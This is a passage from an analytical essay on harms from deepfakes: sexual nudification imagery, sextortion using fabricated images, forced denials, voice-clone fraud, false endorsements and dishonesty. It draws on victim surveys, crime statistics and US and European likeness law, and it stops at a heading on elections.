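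Closing one part of this system often moves the activity elsewhere. In 2025, a platform for sharing AI models banned those that imitated real people, and users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another platform. In May of that year, the largest website for sexual deepfakes, which had more than 650,000 users, shut down after a company it relied on withdrew its service and the site lost its data. The site had attracted many of the people Reddit expelled in 2018, so its users may well have moved to another site. Still, a business that has to rebuild its site and replace its suppliers is easier to disrupt than one that only has to upload a file again.

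### Who makes sexual deepfakes, and why

Researchers know much less about the people who make sexual deepfakes. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 24 young people admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. Three-quarters had made one of a woman or girl, and most had made one of an adult. Seventy per cent had downloaded the software from an app store.

Their reasons varied. A 14-year-old boy wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him, a 15-year-old boy was curious what the picture would look like, an 18-year-old man was sexually aroused, and an 18-year-old woman did it "because I was dared to". About two-thirds had shared the result, most often with people at school or with contacts they knew only online, and a quarter had sent it to the person it showed. Another quarter, about six people, had never shown it to anyone. They resemble Öhman's man with the private deepfake, except that they had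 no guarantee their files would stay secret.

These answers only partly support Rini and Cohen's idea that makers want to dominate a particular woman. Revenge fits it well, and so does sending the picture to the victim. Someone who acts on a dare may be thinking more about impressing friends, although he is still using her for their amusement. But 24 people are too few to show how common each motive is, and those who had done something worse may have been less willing to admit it. The sample is also young, so it provides little evidence about adults who target colleagues or former partners.

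Other evidence suggests that many makers choose someone they know. George cites a finding that 63 per cent of users of one deepfake chatbot uploaded pictures of girls or women they knew personally. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, almost half of the people who had experienced any kind of image-based abuse said the culprit was a current or former partner. Nearly 57 per cent said it was a man and about 31 per cent said it was a woman. But those answers mostly concern real images, which a partner has more opportunities to obtain than a classmate does. Nudification may therefore enable more people outside the victim's intimate life to commit this kind of abuse.

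### What happens to victims

The largest body of evidence on effects does not separate fabricated images from real ones. Umbach and colleagues put follow-up questions to 3,189 people who had experienced at least one of five kinds of abuse: someone had filmed them, altered an image of them, stolen one, shared one or threatened to share one. Each person described only their most significant experience. About 61 per cent reported some harm, and a third said their mental health had suffered. Women were about 1.7 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health, and twice as likely to say the same person had abused them in other ways. Men were more likely to say they didn't mind or found it funny.

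Studies of sexual deepfakes are small and mostly based on interviews. In the thesis on 58 survivors that George cites, one woman lost her job after her employer saw the fake video. Another victim, writing about her own experience and that of others, described women who had left school. Survivors said they had permanently changed their behaviour because they were afraid that someone would recognise them or that the abuse would start again. Researchers who interview victims of image-based abuse in general describe similar problems, including post-traumatic stress, isolation and constant watchfulness. Someone whose pictures are online may search for new copies again and again, since removing one leaves the others online.

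Victims' accounts show that a fabricated image can make someone lose her job or her peace of mind, but not how often this happens, since the worst affected may be the most willing to talk. Victims of image-based abuse tend to have more depression and anxiety than other people, but if researchers question everyone only once, they cannot easily tell whether the abuse was the cause. Some victims may have been unhappy beforehand, and an abuser may deliberately choose someone who is already isolated.

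None of this research separates the effect of making an image from the effect of sharing it. The most useful clues are comments that people added to the survey by Umbach and colleagues. A Dutch woman whose abuser had kept the footage to himself did not think it was a problem that he still had it. A Polish woman was "terrified" that her images would reach more people. Many others said that the abuse had not affected them, sometimes because nobody else had seen the pictures. The survey did not offer "no impact" as an answer, so these were mostly people who had chosen "other" when asked about harm, and the number of victims who felt this way is unknown.

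These comments fit the harm-based account better than the view that making the deepfake is what matters, but they do not refute the second view. Kirkpatrick could say that the Dutch woman's abuser wronged her even though she was not upset, just as the trespasser wrongs a homeowner who would not have minded. And the Polish woman's fear shows that an unshared image can do harm once its subject knows it exists, since she can never be sure that it will stay unshared.

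The harm also seems to depend on whether viewers believe the fake, but victims and bystanders disagree about how much. In Thorn's 2024 survey of 1,200 young people, 84 per cent thought that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. A quarter of those who explained why said that people believe the images are real. One 15-year-old girl said that victims "have no way to prove" otherwise. But a 16-year-old girl said that the panic ends once everyone knows the picture is fake. Koplin and Bhatia describe victims who felt that others had seen them naked even though they knew that no one had, which is hard to reconcile with her view. Most of Thorn's respondents were imagining the experience, and people often predict their own reactions badly.

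People who had never been targets overestimated how likely they would be to seek help. Of this group, 62 per cent said they would tell a parent or another trusted relative, and 53 per cent said they would go to the police. Of the 82 who had been targets, only 34 per cent had told a relative and 21 per cent had gone to the police. The most common response was to block the person online. Adults are also reluctant to seek help. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, 31 per cent of victims of image-based abuse had told nobody, and those who took action more often found it unhelpful than helpful. Official complaints and school records will therefore miss many of the people affected.

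### Research that would settle the question

To compare the harm done by fabricated and real images, researchers would need to ask victims of both the same questions. They would also need to ask whether anyone had shared the image, who saw it, whether those people believed it was real, and how long after its creation the victim found out. If fabricated images that circulated distressed victims as much as real ones did, that would be good evidence that it makes little difference to victims whether an image is fake. If victims were much less distressed when everyone knew the image was fake, quick public corrections would be more valuable than some accounts imply.

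Such a survey would have to be very large. Umbach and other colleagues found a rate of 1.2 per cent for deepfakes. At that rate, a sample of 16,693 people contains only about 200 victims. If researchers divided them by gender and by whether anyone had shared their images, each of the four groups would have about 50 people. Researchers could find more victims through helplines, but callers are probably more distressed than victims who don't call.

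Following people over time would help establish cause and effect. Suppose researchers surveyed 20,000 pupils every year about their mental health, attendance and friendships. If 1 per cent became targets in a given year, researchers could compare the 200 new victims' answers with their own earlier ones and with those of thousands of classmates. Some victims would learn of an image before anyone shared it, and changes in their answers could show how much of the damage came from knowing the image existed and how much from its spread.

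An experiment would give a clearer answer, but no ethics committee would let researchers make sexual deepfakes of volunteers and send them to the volunteers' friends. Researchers can run experiments with imaginary cases, but these measure how people judge the abuse, not how it feels to a victim. Even the best study of victims would leave out people who never discover the image, so such studies cannot settle the dispute over Öhman's example of a private deepfake.

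## Blackmail with fabricated images

Sextortion means demanding money, images or acts by threatening to release sexual images of the victim. The blackmailer relies on the fear that the Polish woman in Umbach's survey described, that an image few people have seen will reach many more. Until recently, an offender usually had to obtain such an image first.

### What the offender no longer needs

In the older kind of sextortion, someone poses as an admirer, wins the victim's trust and asks for a picture or secretly records a video call. Sometimes the offender is a former partner who already has the pictures. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) reports more results from the organisation's autumn 2024 survey, in which 285 respondents had faced such threats before turning 18. Of these, 44 per cent had knowingly shared an image, willingly or under pressure. The same proportion said the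 offender had recorded them or taken a screenshot without their consent. One 13-year-old boy who had never been a target thought he was safe because he had "never even taken a naughty picture".

Nudification makes that reasoning unsafe. An offender now needs only an ordinary photograph and a way to reach the victim, so he can make the threat in his first message. Thorn points out that this can happen whether or not the victim has ever shared an intimate picture.

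A blackmailer may contact someone other than the person shown in the images. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety to keep ahead of threat* (2026) describes a British secondary school that received sexual images of its pupils, which blackmailers had made from photographs on its website. They threatened to circulate the images unless the school paid. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed about 150 of them as child abuse material and added their digital fingerprints to a blocking list for technology companies.

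Such cases do not yet seem to be common. Schools Week's *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online* quotes a law firm that advises more than 1,300 British schools. The firm was "absolutely inundated" with questions after the case became public, but had not yet had to help a school that had been threatened. The Internet Watch Foundation's *New guidance for parents and carers* (2026) suggests limiting who can see children's pictures. This is sensible, but like the advice to women to post less, it requires possible victims to give something up.

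Offenders could already bluff before AI. Almost a quarter of the victims in Thorn's survey said that someone had threatened them with a picture of another person and claimed it showed the victim. A 13-year-old girl described a bully at school who did this. A deepfake makes the bluff more convincing because it has the victim's own face. It also makes a promise to delete the image nearly meaningless, because the offender can delete it and make another from the same photograph.

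### The puzzle about blackmail

Philosophers and lawyers have long found ordinary blackmail puzzling. Suppose a man learns that his neighbour is having an affair. He may lawfully tell the neighbour's wife, and he may lawfully ask the neighbour for £5,000. But if he threatens to tell her unless the neighbour pays, he commits a serious crime. It is hard to see why backing a lawful request with the threat of a lawful act is so wrong, especially if the neighbour would rather pay than have his wife find out.

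The legal scholar James Lindgren argued in 1984 that the blackmailer bargains with something that belongs to other people. The wife has an interest in knowing about the affair, and the blackmailer trades it away for his own profit. This explains the example well but works less well for a secret that nobody else has any claim to know, such as an embarrassing but harmless hobby. Another answer is that if people could legally sell their silence, some would make a living by digging up secrets.

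The puzzle mostly doesn't arise for sextortion, because the offender has no right to do what he threatens. The rival accounts of what makes deepfakes wrong differ over making one in private, but on all of them it is wrong to publish a sexual deepfake of a living woman against her will. Demanding money under that threat, whether the picture is real or fabricated, is no more puzzling than demanding it under a threat to burn down her house. A fabricated picture does remove one complication, because the woman in it may have nothing to hide, unlike the neighbour, who was hiding something from his wife.

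Some of the puzzle remains in less typical cases. A satirist may be free to publish an obviously fake video of a minister asleep at his desk, but if she offers to withhold it for £5,000, she is in much the same position as the man who knows about the affair. Or someone might discover that a stranger has made a sexual deepfake of a colleague, and demand money from her for not telling her employer that it exists. What he threatens to say is true, and a friend might say it to protect her. Where publishing a sexual deepfake is still legal, lawyers also have to explain why the law should punish a threat to publish one, even though the threat is clearly wrong.

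### A prosecuted case

*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, reports that James Strahler harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with messages that included real and fabricated nude images of them. He also demanded that the women's mothers send him nude photographs of themselves, threatening to circulate sexual images he had made of their daughters if they refused. The threat was credible, since he sent fabricated videos of at least one woman to her coworkers. The publication he threatened was itself a crime under the Take It Down Act of 2025, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people online, including AI forgeries, without their consent.

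Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, publishing digital forgeries and producing obscene images of child abuse. Prosecutors believe he is the first person convicted under the Act. He received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. That sentence covers all his crimes, so it is a poor guide to what a court would impose for the threats alone.

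Like many offenders, Strahler wanted pictures instead of money. In Thorn's survey, 39 per cent of victims had faced a demand for more sexual images of themselves and 22 per cent a demand for money. Boys and young men were more likely to face demands for money, at 36 per cent. One in ten victims had given in by sending the offender sexual images of someone else, such as a friend or sibling.

### How many cases involve a fabricated image

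Reports of sextortion are numerous and mostly rising, but few organisations publish how many involve a fabricated image. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025 but does not give the number that involved AI. Of the 89,129 complaints about extortion of every kind, 1,764, or 2 per cent, mentioned AI.

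That 2 per cent could be too low or too high as an estimate for sextortion. A victim may know that a picture is fake but not think to mention AI. Some of the complaints that do mention AI may be about threats written by chatbots, or about blackmail that had nothing to do with sex.

NCMEC (2026) counts more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024, but does not say how many involved fabricated images. For the first half of 2025, NCMEC (2025) lists 23,593 reports of financial sextortion and 440,419 reports connected with generative AI, but does not say how many were both. Most of the AI reports came from Amazon's check of its training data, so they provide almost no information about blackmail.

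British figures at least set an upper limit on the share of sextortion reports that involve fakes. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the counselling service Childline run Report Remove, a helpline for children who are worried about sexual images of themselves. In 2025, analysts confirmed that 1,175 reports contained child abuse imagery. The IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) classes 394 of these as sextortion, or 34 per cent, up from 23 per cent the year before. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 221 confirmed reports in 2025 in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake. Depending on how many of those were also sextortion cases, fakes could account for anywhere from none to 56 per cent of confirmed sextortion reports.

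Children sent the helpline 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 they sent in all of 2025. But these figures can include cases without blackmail, such as a classmate sharing a fake for fun.

Of these organisations, only Thorn asked victims directly. Thirteen per cent, or about 37 people, said someone had made a deepfake nude of them and threatened to share it. The sample was so small that chance could easily move the result by four percentage points. Those aged 18 to 20 were describing events from before they turned 18, when the software was harder to use, so the share among new cases is probably higher now. It still seems likely that most sextortion of young people in 2024 did not depend on deepfakes.

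AI is therefore not the obvious explanation for the general rise. In Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025), an NCMEC official said that blackmail of children had become much faster by late 2023. Fabricating images could speed it up, but so could gangs using practised scripts. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Sexually Coerced Extortion* describes a method that doesn't require deepfakes. Criminals trick boys into intimate video calls, secretly record them and demand money soon afterwards. They then send the picture back covered in threats, false criminal accusations and sometimes the boy's personal details.

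### Faked kidnappings and threats to officials

A fabricated recording can also support a threat against someone else. In a "virtual kidnapping", the criminal demands a ransom from the family of someone who has not been abducted. The FBI has warned that criminals alter pictures or video to serve as "proof of life", evidence that a captive is alive. In the related "distress" scam, the criminal uses a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. Complaints to the FBI about distress scams reported losses of more than $5 million in 2025. The FBI counts these scams with romance fraud, so its extortion figures leave them out.

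Faked kidnappings are closer to fraud than to blackmail over an image. The criminal has no captive to hurt, and the family will discover this if the supposedly kidnapped relative answers the phone. A sextortion victim cannot end the threat so easily, because the offender can still release the image even if everyone knows it is fake.

A blackmailer could demand a vote, a contract or a court ruling from an official instead of money. The public would then bear much of the harm, probably without knowing it. Researchers looking for sexual deepfakes of legislators have found plenty of material that someone could use this way, but this doesn't show that anyone has. The FBI has no separate category for such threats. In 2025 it warned about messages impersonating senior American officials, which is a different threat from blackmail.

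### Whether victims can simply call the image a fake

One hopeful prediction is that deepfakes will eventually make blackmail ineffective. Once everyone knows how easily software can fabricate a sexual picture, victims could dismiss even real pictures as fake, and the threat to release them would lose its force. This would be a welcome form of what *Deep Fakes* calls the liar's dividend, because the person escaping exposure would be a victim instead of a wrongdoer.

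The prediction is partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that releasing an image would cost a woman 10,000 in lost work and damaged relationships if people believed it was real. It would also cost her the equivalent of 4,000 in shame whether they believed it or not. The most she would rationally pay to prevent its release is the 10,000 multiplied by the chance of belief, plus the 4,000:

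- if the chance of belief is 90 per cent, 0.9 × 10,000 + 4,000 = 13,000
- if the chance of belief is 20 per cent, 0.2 × 10,000 + 4,000 = 6,000

Widespread doubt has cut the value of the threat by more than half, to 6,000. The threat would still be worth 4,000 if nobody believed the image. It is realistic to count shame, since victims can feel exposed by an image that nobody believes.

Meanwhile the number of possible targets grows. Suppose a blackmailer could once threaten only the 100 people whose intimate pictures he could obtain, but can now threaten 1,000 people whose photographs are public. The most he could extract in total rises from 1.3 million to 6 million. In this example, the total would fall only if the number of targets grew by a factor of less than about 2.2.

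Reducing the most that victims would pay also matters only if blackmailers demand close to that amount. Someone willing to pay 6,000 will pay 500 just as readily as someone willing to pay 13,000. Actual payments are often small. In sextortion reports to the FBI in 2025, people under 20 lost an average of about $115 per report, counting reports with no loss. The average for people over 60 was about $2,400, so doubt might protect older victims more.

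For some victims, even a 20 per cent chance that people will believe the images is too high. Some children outside Britain have told the Internet Watch Foundation that their lives would be in danger if their pictures came out. Denial is also less convincing when the offender is a former boyfriend, because people can easily imagine that he has real pictures. Offenders who know their victims in person also carry out threats more often. In Thorn's survey, a third of victims who knew the offender in person said the offender had carried out at least one threat, compared with 8 per cent of those who knew the offender only online.

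A better reason for optimism is that paying rarely stops the blackmail, according to NCMEC. The calculation assumes that paying would definitely prevent the release. If the woman in the example thought that paying would only halve the chance of release, she should pay no more than 3,000, and less if she expected new demands. Paying is even less worthwhile because the blackmailer can easily make another fake. This reasoning may not help a frightened teenager who has minutes to decide, but public advice can at least prepare people before a threat arrives.

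### Data that would settle the question

We cannot tell from the number of reports whether blackmail is becoming more profitable. Among Americans over 60, complaints to the FBI about all kinds of extortion fell from 12,618 in 2024 to 9,111 in 2025, while reported losses more than doubled, from $24.9 million to $54.3 million. Reports could also rise for an encouraging reason, if victims felt less ashamed to ask for help because everyone knew about deepfakes. Technology companies file most of the sextortion reports that reach NCMEC, so the total also depends on how hard those companies look, and it may fall when offenders move to encrypted apps.

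Repeated surveys would avoid some of these problems, but only if researchers kept the questions the same. In 2023, 6 per cent of the children aged 9 to 17 whom Thorn surveyed said they had experienced sextortion. In the 2024 survey, 20 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 said they had. Thorn thinks the real rate has risen, but also suspects that moving the question nearer the start of the survey contributed to the increase. The children in the second survey were also older.

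Police and helplines could learn much more by recording whether the image in each case was real, fabricated or of someone else, how much the offender demanded, whether the victim paid, and whether the offender released the image anyway. Payment companies could help check the amounts, since 79 per cent of victims in Thorn's survey who faced demands for money said the offender wanted it through a payment app. Only 7 per cent of all victims in the survey said they had paid.

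If blackmail is losing force because people doubt that images are real, a smaller share of victims should pay. The drop should be largest among adults whom strangers threaten with real pictures, because they gain most from being able to call a picture fake. If fabricated images are exposing new people to blackmail, a growing share of victims should be people who never shared an intimate image and were never secretly recorded. Both could happen at once, and total payments would then show which effect was larger.

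## False statements, false endorsements and damaged reputations

Many public deepfakes contain nothing sexual and cause harm through what the person seems to say. Someone may lose a job over a remark she never made, or discover a fake of herself recommending a product she has never heard of. Some of this harm occurs even if nobody believes the fake.

### Having to deny it

Rini and Cohen tell a legend in which the American politician Lyndon Johnson, facing defeat in a Texas election, told an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. The aide objected that nobody would believe it. Johnson said he knew that, but he wanted to make the man deny it.

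The story is almost certainly untrue, but it is easy to imagine a modern version in which a deepfake video shows a politician having sex with a pig. Most people realise that the video is fake and laugh anyway. Opponents turn up at rallies in pig costumes, and respectable journalists start hinting at the video in interviews. Eventually the politician calls a press conference and denies it on live television.

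Rini and Cohen think this harms him even if everyone accepts the denial at once. They call it illocutionary harm, the harm people suffer when someone unjustly forces them to speak. An illocutionary act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising, ordering or denying. They draw on the philosopher Rachel McKinney's work on "extracted speech", such as a confession that police get from an innocent suspect by psychological pressure. Extracting the confession can be wrong even if it doesn't lead to an unjust conviction, because it overrides the suspect's control over what he says.

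A deepfake can wrong someone even when what it says is true, which is the best reply to the objection that the politician suffers only embarrassment and damage to his reputation, harms that need no new name. In 2001, before the actress Portia de Rossi had come out publicly, a tabloid published genuine photographs of her with her girlfriend. She was determined never to deny that she was a lesbian but did not feel brave enough to discuss it, so for several years she avoided the subject with reporters. Rini and Cohen imagine that someone had released a deepfake of her announcing that she was a proud lesbian. Newspapers would have reported it as news unless she disowned it, and she could hardly have done that without confirming or denying the rumour. The video would have been false only in showing her saying it, and her complaint would be that somebody else had decided when she had to speak.

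This shows that the harm is distinct, but it doesn't show that the harm explains why the fake is wrong. Politicians often have to answer questions they would rather avoid, and a reporter who makes a minister discuss a real scandal does nothing wrong. The pressure on de Rossi would have been unjust because it came from a fabrication, so we would need some other reason to object to the fabrication itself.

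Politicians already face this pressure. In August 2025 the US senator Amy Klobuchar published an article in the *New York Times* called "What I Didn't Say About Sydney Sweeney", one of several political examples that the legal scholar Rothman (2026) cites in *Reframing Deepfakes*. A senator can at least get her denial printed, but a private person may have to explain herself to one acquaintance after another without knowing who has seen the video. Rini and Cohen grant that a forged letter or a text from a stolen phone could do the same thing, but they worry that deepfakes make it easy for rival coworkers, former lovers and bored teenagers.

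### Fakes that give orders

Most deepfakes seem to document something that happened. In 2023 the philosopher Tom Roberts pointed out that in others, the person shown speaks directly to the viewer, with an order, a request, an invitation or a plea. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to lay down their arms. It was crude, and probably few people believed it. But if it had worked, the main damage would have been soldiers leaving their positions, rather than a false belief about a speech.

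Fraudsters have had more success with the telephone. In 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary within the hour. The executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and way of speaking, and he paid. The caller later rang again to ask for more, but the executive became suspicious and refused. The company's insurer believed that the criminals had used software to imitate the voice.

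The company lost money, but Roberts's account suggests that the fraudster also wronged the German executive, even if the executive lost nothing. The fraud worked because the executive's colleague trusted him, and the fraudster had no right to use that trust. Roberts compares two fakes that bring in the same amount of money, one imitating an anonymous official and the other a child calling a parent for help. The second seems much worse, and he thinks this is because it invades a valued relationship.

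The comparison is not quite fair, because the second fake also terrifies the parent. A better test is a fake in which a daughter cheerfully asks her father for €50 towards a birthday present. He isn't frightened and would hardly miss the money. The daughter could still reasonably resent that someone had used her father's affection for her to rob him, whereas the anonymous official has no similar complaint.

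Roberts doesn't think these fakes always work. A prime minister's staff, for example, will not obey a strange voice on the phone. But a fake appeal for donations can succeed by fooling only a few of the many people it reaches, and people may not check a request that is urgent or seems trivial. Someone faking an order can also make it harder to discover, for instance by telling the listener to keep it confidential.

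### Two damaged reputations

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of a high school in Pikesville, Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He went on leave and received threats, and police watched his house. In April police announced that the recording was fake and arrested the school's athletic director. They said the athletic director had made it in retaliation because the principal was looking into his use of school money. A year later the athletic director accepted a conviction for disrupting school activities, without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail.

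The principal had an unusually good chance of clearing his name, since police investigated, experts examined the recording and a court convicted someone. The police still took three months to say publicly that the recording was fake. The conviction was also for disrupting a school, which most people would not regard as the main wrong done to him.

The second case involved an edited recording, not a deepfake, but it shows how a recording can give powerful people a reason to act. In 2015 an anti-abortion group, the Center for Medical Progress, released secret recordings of a meeting with a representative of Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions and other health care. According to Rini and Cohen, the group had maliciously edited them so that she seemed to admit that the organisation profited from selling fetal body parts. Several states cut its funding. Donald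 Trump, then a candidate for president, cited the recordings as a reason to end its federal funding, and in 2019 his administration cut off some of it. Planned Parenthood did not sue for defamation, but a jury later awarded it more than $2 million for the group's deception, trespass and secret recording.

It is hard to know how much difference the recordings made. A fake may harm someone with determined enemies even if it would not have convinced a neutral audience. Many of the politicians who cut the funding already opposed abortion and may have wanted an excuse more than evidence. The same may be true of some who demanded that the governor of Jakarta go to prison over the edited speech about the Koran. The lecturer who had edited the speech also went to prison, for a hate crime.

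But deepfakes can also influence neutral viewers. Hughes, Fried and colleagues tested how deepfakes affect viewers psychologically and stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*.

### Fake endorsements

Advertisers and swindlers use deepfakes because people trust familiar faces. Rothman's examples include a dental advertisement with a fake Tom Hanks, a fake Taylor Swift promoting Le Creuset cookware, and a fake Doritos commercial with Will Ferrell that neither Ferrell nor the company had authorised.

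A false endorsement can harm both buyers and the celebrity. Buyers may pay for something worthless, or for something they would not have chosen without the endorsement. If the fake shows a doctor recommending a remedy, they may also give up a treatment that works. The celebrity may lose real endorsement deals or be paid less for them, since companies will pay less for someone who appears in many other advertisements. Both can be harmed even if the product is good. Even if Swift owned many Le Creuset pans, the advertisement would still be false, because it implies that she agreed to recommend them.

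A fake performance can also compete with the performer. In 2023 a song called "Heart on My Sleeve", which used AI to imitate the singers Drake and The Weeknd, became a hit, and people mistook it for a new release. The song did not make either man look bad, but singers may lose income if listeners who can get a convincing imitation do not pay for the original.

### Who is dishonest

Many people who spread a deepfake believe it. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (Flattery and Miller, 2024) distinguishes them from the maker by who intentionally distorts the facts. Flattery and Miller define dishonesty as intentionally misrepresenting the facts as one sees them, in a setting where one understands that people expect the truth.

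*How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Flattery, 2025), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives the example of Doug, who dislikes a politician called Ethel. He makes a deepfake in which she laughs at racist jokes with Frank, a racist internet personality she has never met, and posts it all over social media. Hank sees the video, believes it and shares it because he is shocked. Both Doug and Hank deceive people, but only Doug is dishonest, because Hank thinks that what he is sharing is true.

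Doug misrepresents Ethel's sense of humour, and the video also implies that she met Frank, that someone filmed them and that she agreed to it. Even if he didn't think about all of this, Flattery and Miller are inclined to call him dishonest about such details if a moment's thought would have revealed them and he would have gone ahead regardless.

Many people who share a fake fall between Doug and Hank, because they don't care whether it is real. Flattery and Miller compare such sharing to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech by someone indifferent to its truth, and count it as dishonest, which seems right. But Hank may not be blameless either. If he had good reason to doubt the video and could easily have checked it, he was careless with Ethel's reputation. We need more than an account of honesty to decide how careful he should have been.

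Flattery and Miller apply the same standard to well-meant deepfakes. De Ruiter thought David Beckham's malaria video needed no label, but Flattery and Miller consider it partly dishonest, because the charity knew he had not spoken all the languages in it. They think a label probably makes a deepfake honest if the maker adds it to prevent deception and believes it will work. A notice in the closing credits fails this test, since the maker knows many viewers will never see it.

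This standard is reasonable for a notice that hardly anyone will read, but it may be too strict for a prominent one. A maker might expect a few viewers to miss even a large caption and be deceived, but she is trying to prevent that, and we don't usually call people dishonest when such efforts fail. This affects how much of the technology we should condemn. Miller (2026) argues in *The Honesty Crisis Surrounding Deepfakes* that making and sharing deepfakes is typically dishonest. This is plausible for fakes that people post as real, but less so for clearly labeled ones.

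A deepfake can be dishonest even if the person it imitates consents, because it can deceive other people. Eric Adams, then the mayor of New York, used automated phone calls in which a clone of his voice addressed residents in their native languages. He consented to the use of his voice, but residents could have come away thinking that he spoke their language. Flattery and Miller tentatively conclude that making a private deepfake, by contrast, is not dishonest even without consent, because it has no audience to deceive. On that view, the man in Öhman's example did not lie by making his video, though he may have wronged the woman in it in some other way.

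### What the older remedies miss

If Ethel wants to sue in the United States, she has three main options, each of which deals with a different part of the problem.

Defamation covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. As a politician, Ethel would also have to prove that Doug knew the video was false or recklessly ignored the truth. This requirement often defeats public figures who sue newspapers, but it should be easier to meet against someone who fabricated the video himself, though finding him may be harder. Her claims against Hank or the website would probably fail, because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects websites and their users from liability for what other people post.

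Defamation law doesn't help someone whom a fake presents in a good light. If a deepfake showed a bereaved father tearfully forgiving his son's killer, people might admire him, but he could be outraged. False light, one of the privacy claims William Prosser listed, may cover this case, because it concerns false portrayals that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. However, the maker must usually have publicised the fake widely, so sending it to three colleagues would not be enough, and some states don't recognise the claim.

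The right of publicity is a legal right to control the commercial use of one's name and likeness. It doesn't depend on damage to reputation, so it is the natural remedy for a fake endorsement. The singer Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials, sued the snack company Frito-Lay after it hired a man to imitate his voice in a radio advertisement for Doritos. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld an award of $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation. The court protected Waits even though Kirkpatrick's distinction between depicting someone and simulating them with software would have made the imitation easier to excuse.

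The ruling is less useful to people who are not famous, because it protects distinctive voices that are already widely known. Many states let anyone sue over the use of their identity, but Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, an online guide, warns that the limits of these claims vary widely from state to state.

The right of publicity can also apply when nothing is false. Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball at a fair in Ohio, and a local television station showed his entire 15-second act on the news. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), the Supreme Court decided that the constitutional protection of the press did not prevent him from suing. It reasoned that people who could watch the whole act at home had less reason to pay to see it. The same reasoning could help singers whose imitators compete with them.

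The table shows how the three claims usually apply in American law.

| Deepfake | Defamation | False light | Right of publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist remarks that people believe | Yes | Yes, if it spreads widely | Usually not |
| An absurd act that nobody believes | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
| An endorsement of a harmless product | Usually not | Doubtful | Yes |
| A true announcement the person never made | Doubtful | Doubtful | Usually not |
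| A cloned voice ordering a payment | Usually not | No, because few people hear it | Doubtful |
| A dead person | No | No | In some states |

All three mostly fail to cover illocutionary harm. The politician in the pig video cannot easily sue for defamation, because viewers don't take the video as fact, or for false endorsement, because nobody is using him to sell anything. The executive whose voice the fraudsters cloned also has little to sue for, because fraud law protects the company that lost the money rather than him.

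### Newer likeness laws

Legislators have passed hundreds of laws on deepfakes in the past few years, according to Rothman, but they disagree about what the laws should prevent. Pennsylvania's criminal law on forged likenesses covers only fakes likely to deceive a reasonable person. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 instead covers replicas that the person did not authorise. New York used to protect dead people only against replicas likely to deceive the public, but it removed that condition in December 2025.

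Rothman thinks lawmakers have been wrong to sort deepfakes by subject, such as elections, pornography or music. She classifies them by whether the person shown authorised the fake and whether it deceives the public into thinking it is authentic. Her four categories are unauthorised, authorised, deceptively authorised and fictional deepfakes.

The Hanks advertisement was unauthorised and deceptive. A clearly labelled sexual deepfake is usually unauthorised but not deceptive. The New York mayor's calls were authorised but potentially deceptive. Rothman presumes that a fake is harmless if it is authorised and deceives nobody, even if some actors lose work because of it. She would leave that problem to collective bargaining and the market. She would also permit some unauthorised fakes, such as political commentary that misleads no one.

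Her two questions separate the complaint of the person shown from the complaint of the audience. Arguments about consent tend to leave out the audience, as does much of the new legislation. Rothman believes that some of it even encourages deceptive fakes by making them legitimate. If the law treats a voice as property, a young singer can license hers to a record company, which can then release songs she never sang. She has agreed, but listeners may still think they are hearing her. In *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, Popp describes Rothman's fear that Congress is close to making a "horrible mistake".

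In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a different legal basis by seeking to amend copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face, body or voice. Rothman (2025), in *Copyrighting People*, questions whether copyright is the right framework for deepfakes. One reason for doubt is that copyright normally belongs to whoever created a work. A photographer, for example, usually owns the copyright in a portrait photograph, rather than the person in it.

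The main American proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person had not licensed, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) explains. Treating the right as intellectual property helps victims because Section 230 does not protect websites from intellectual property claims. But it also gives platforms a reason to remove lawful material as a precaution. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real harms to privacy.

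The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that a few senators were worried about free speech but thought they could resolve the problem before a full vote. On 30 September, before the bill reached a full vote, the Republican senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes this as part of a long dispute with his colleague Marsha Blackburn over how to regulate AI.

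## Whether deepfakes have changed elections

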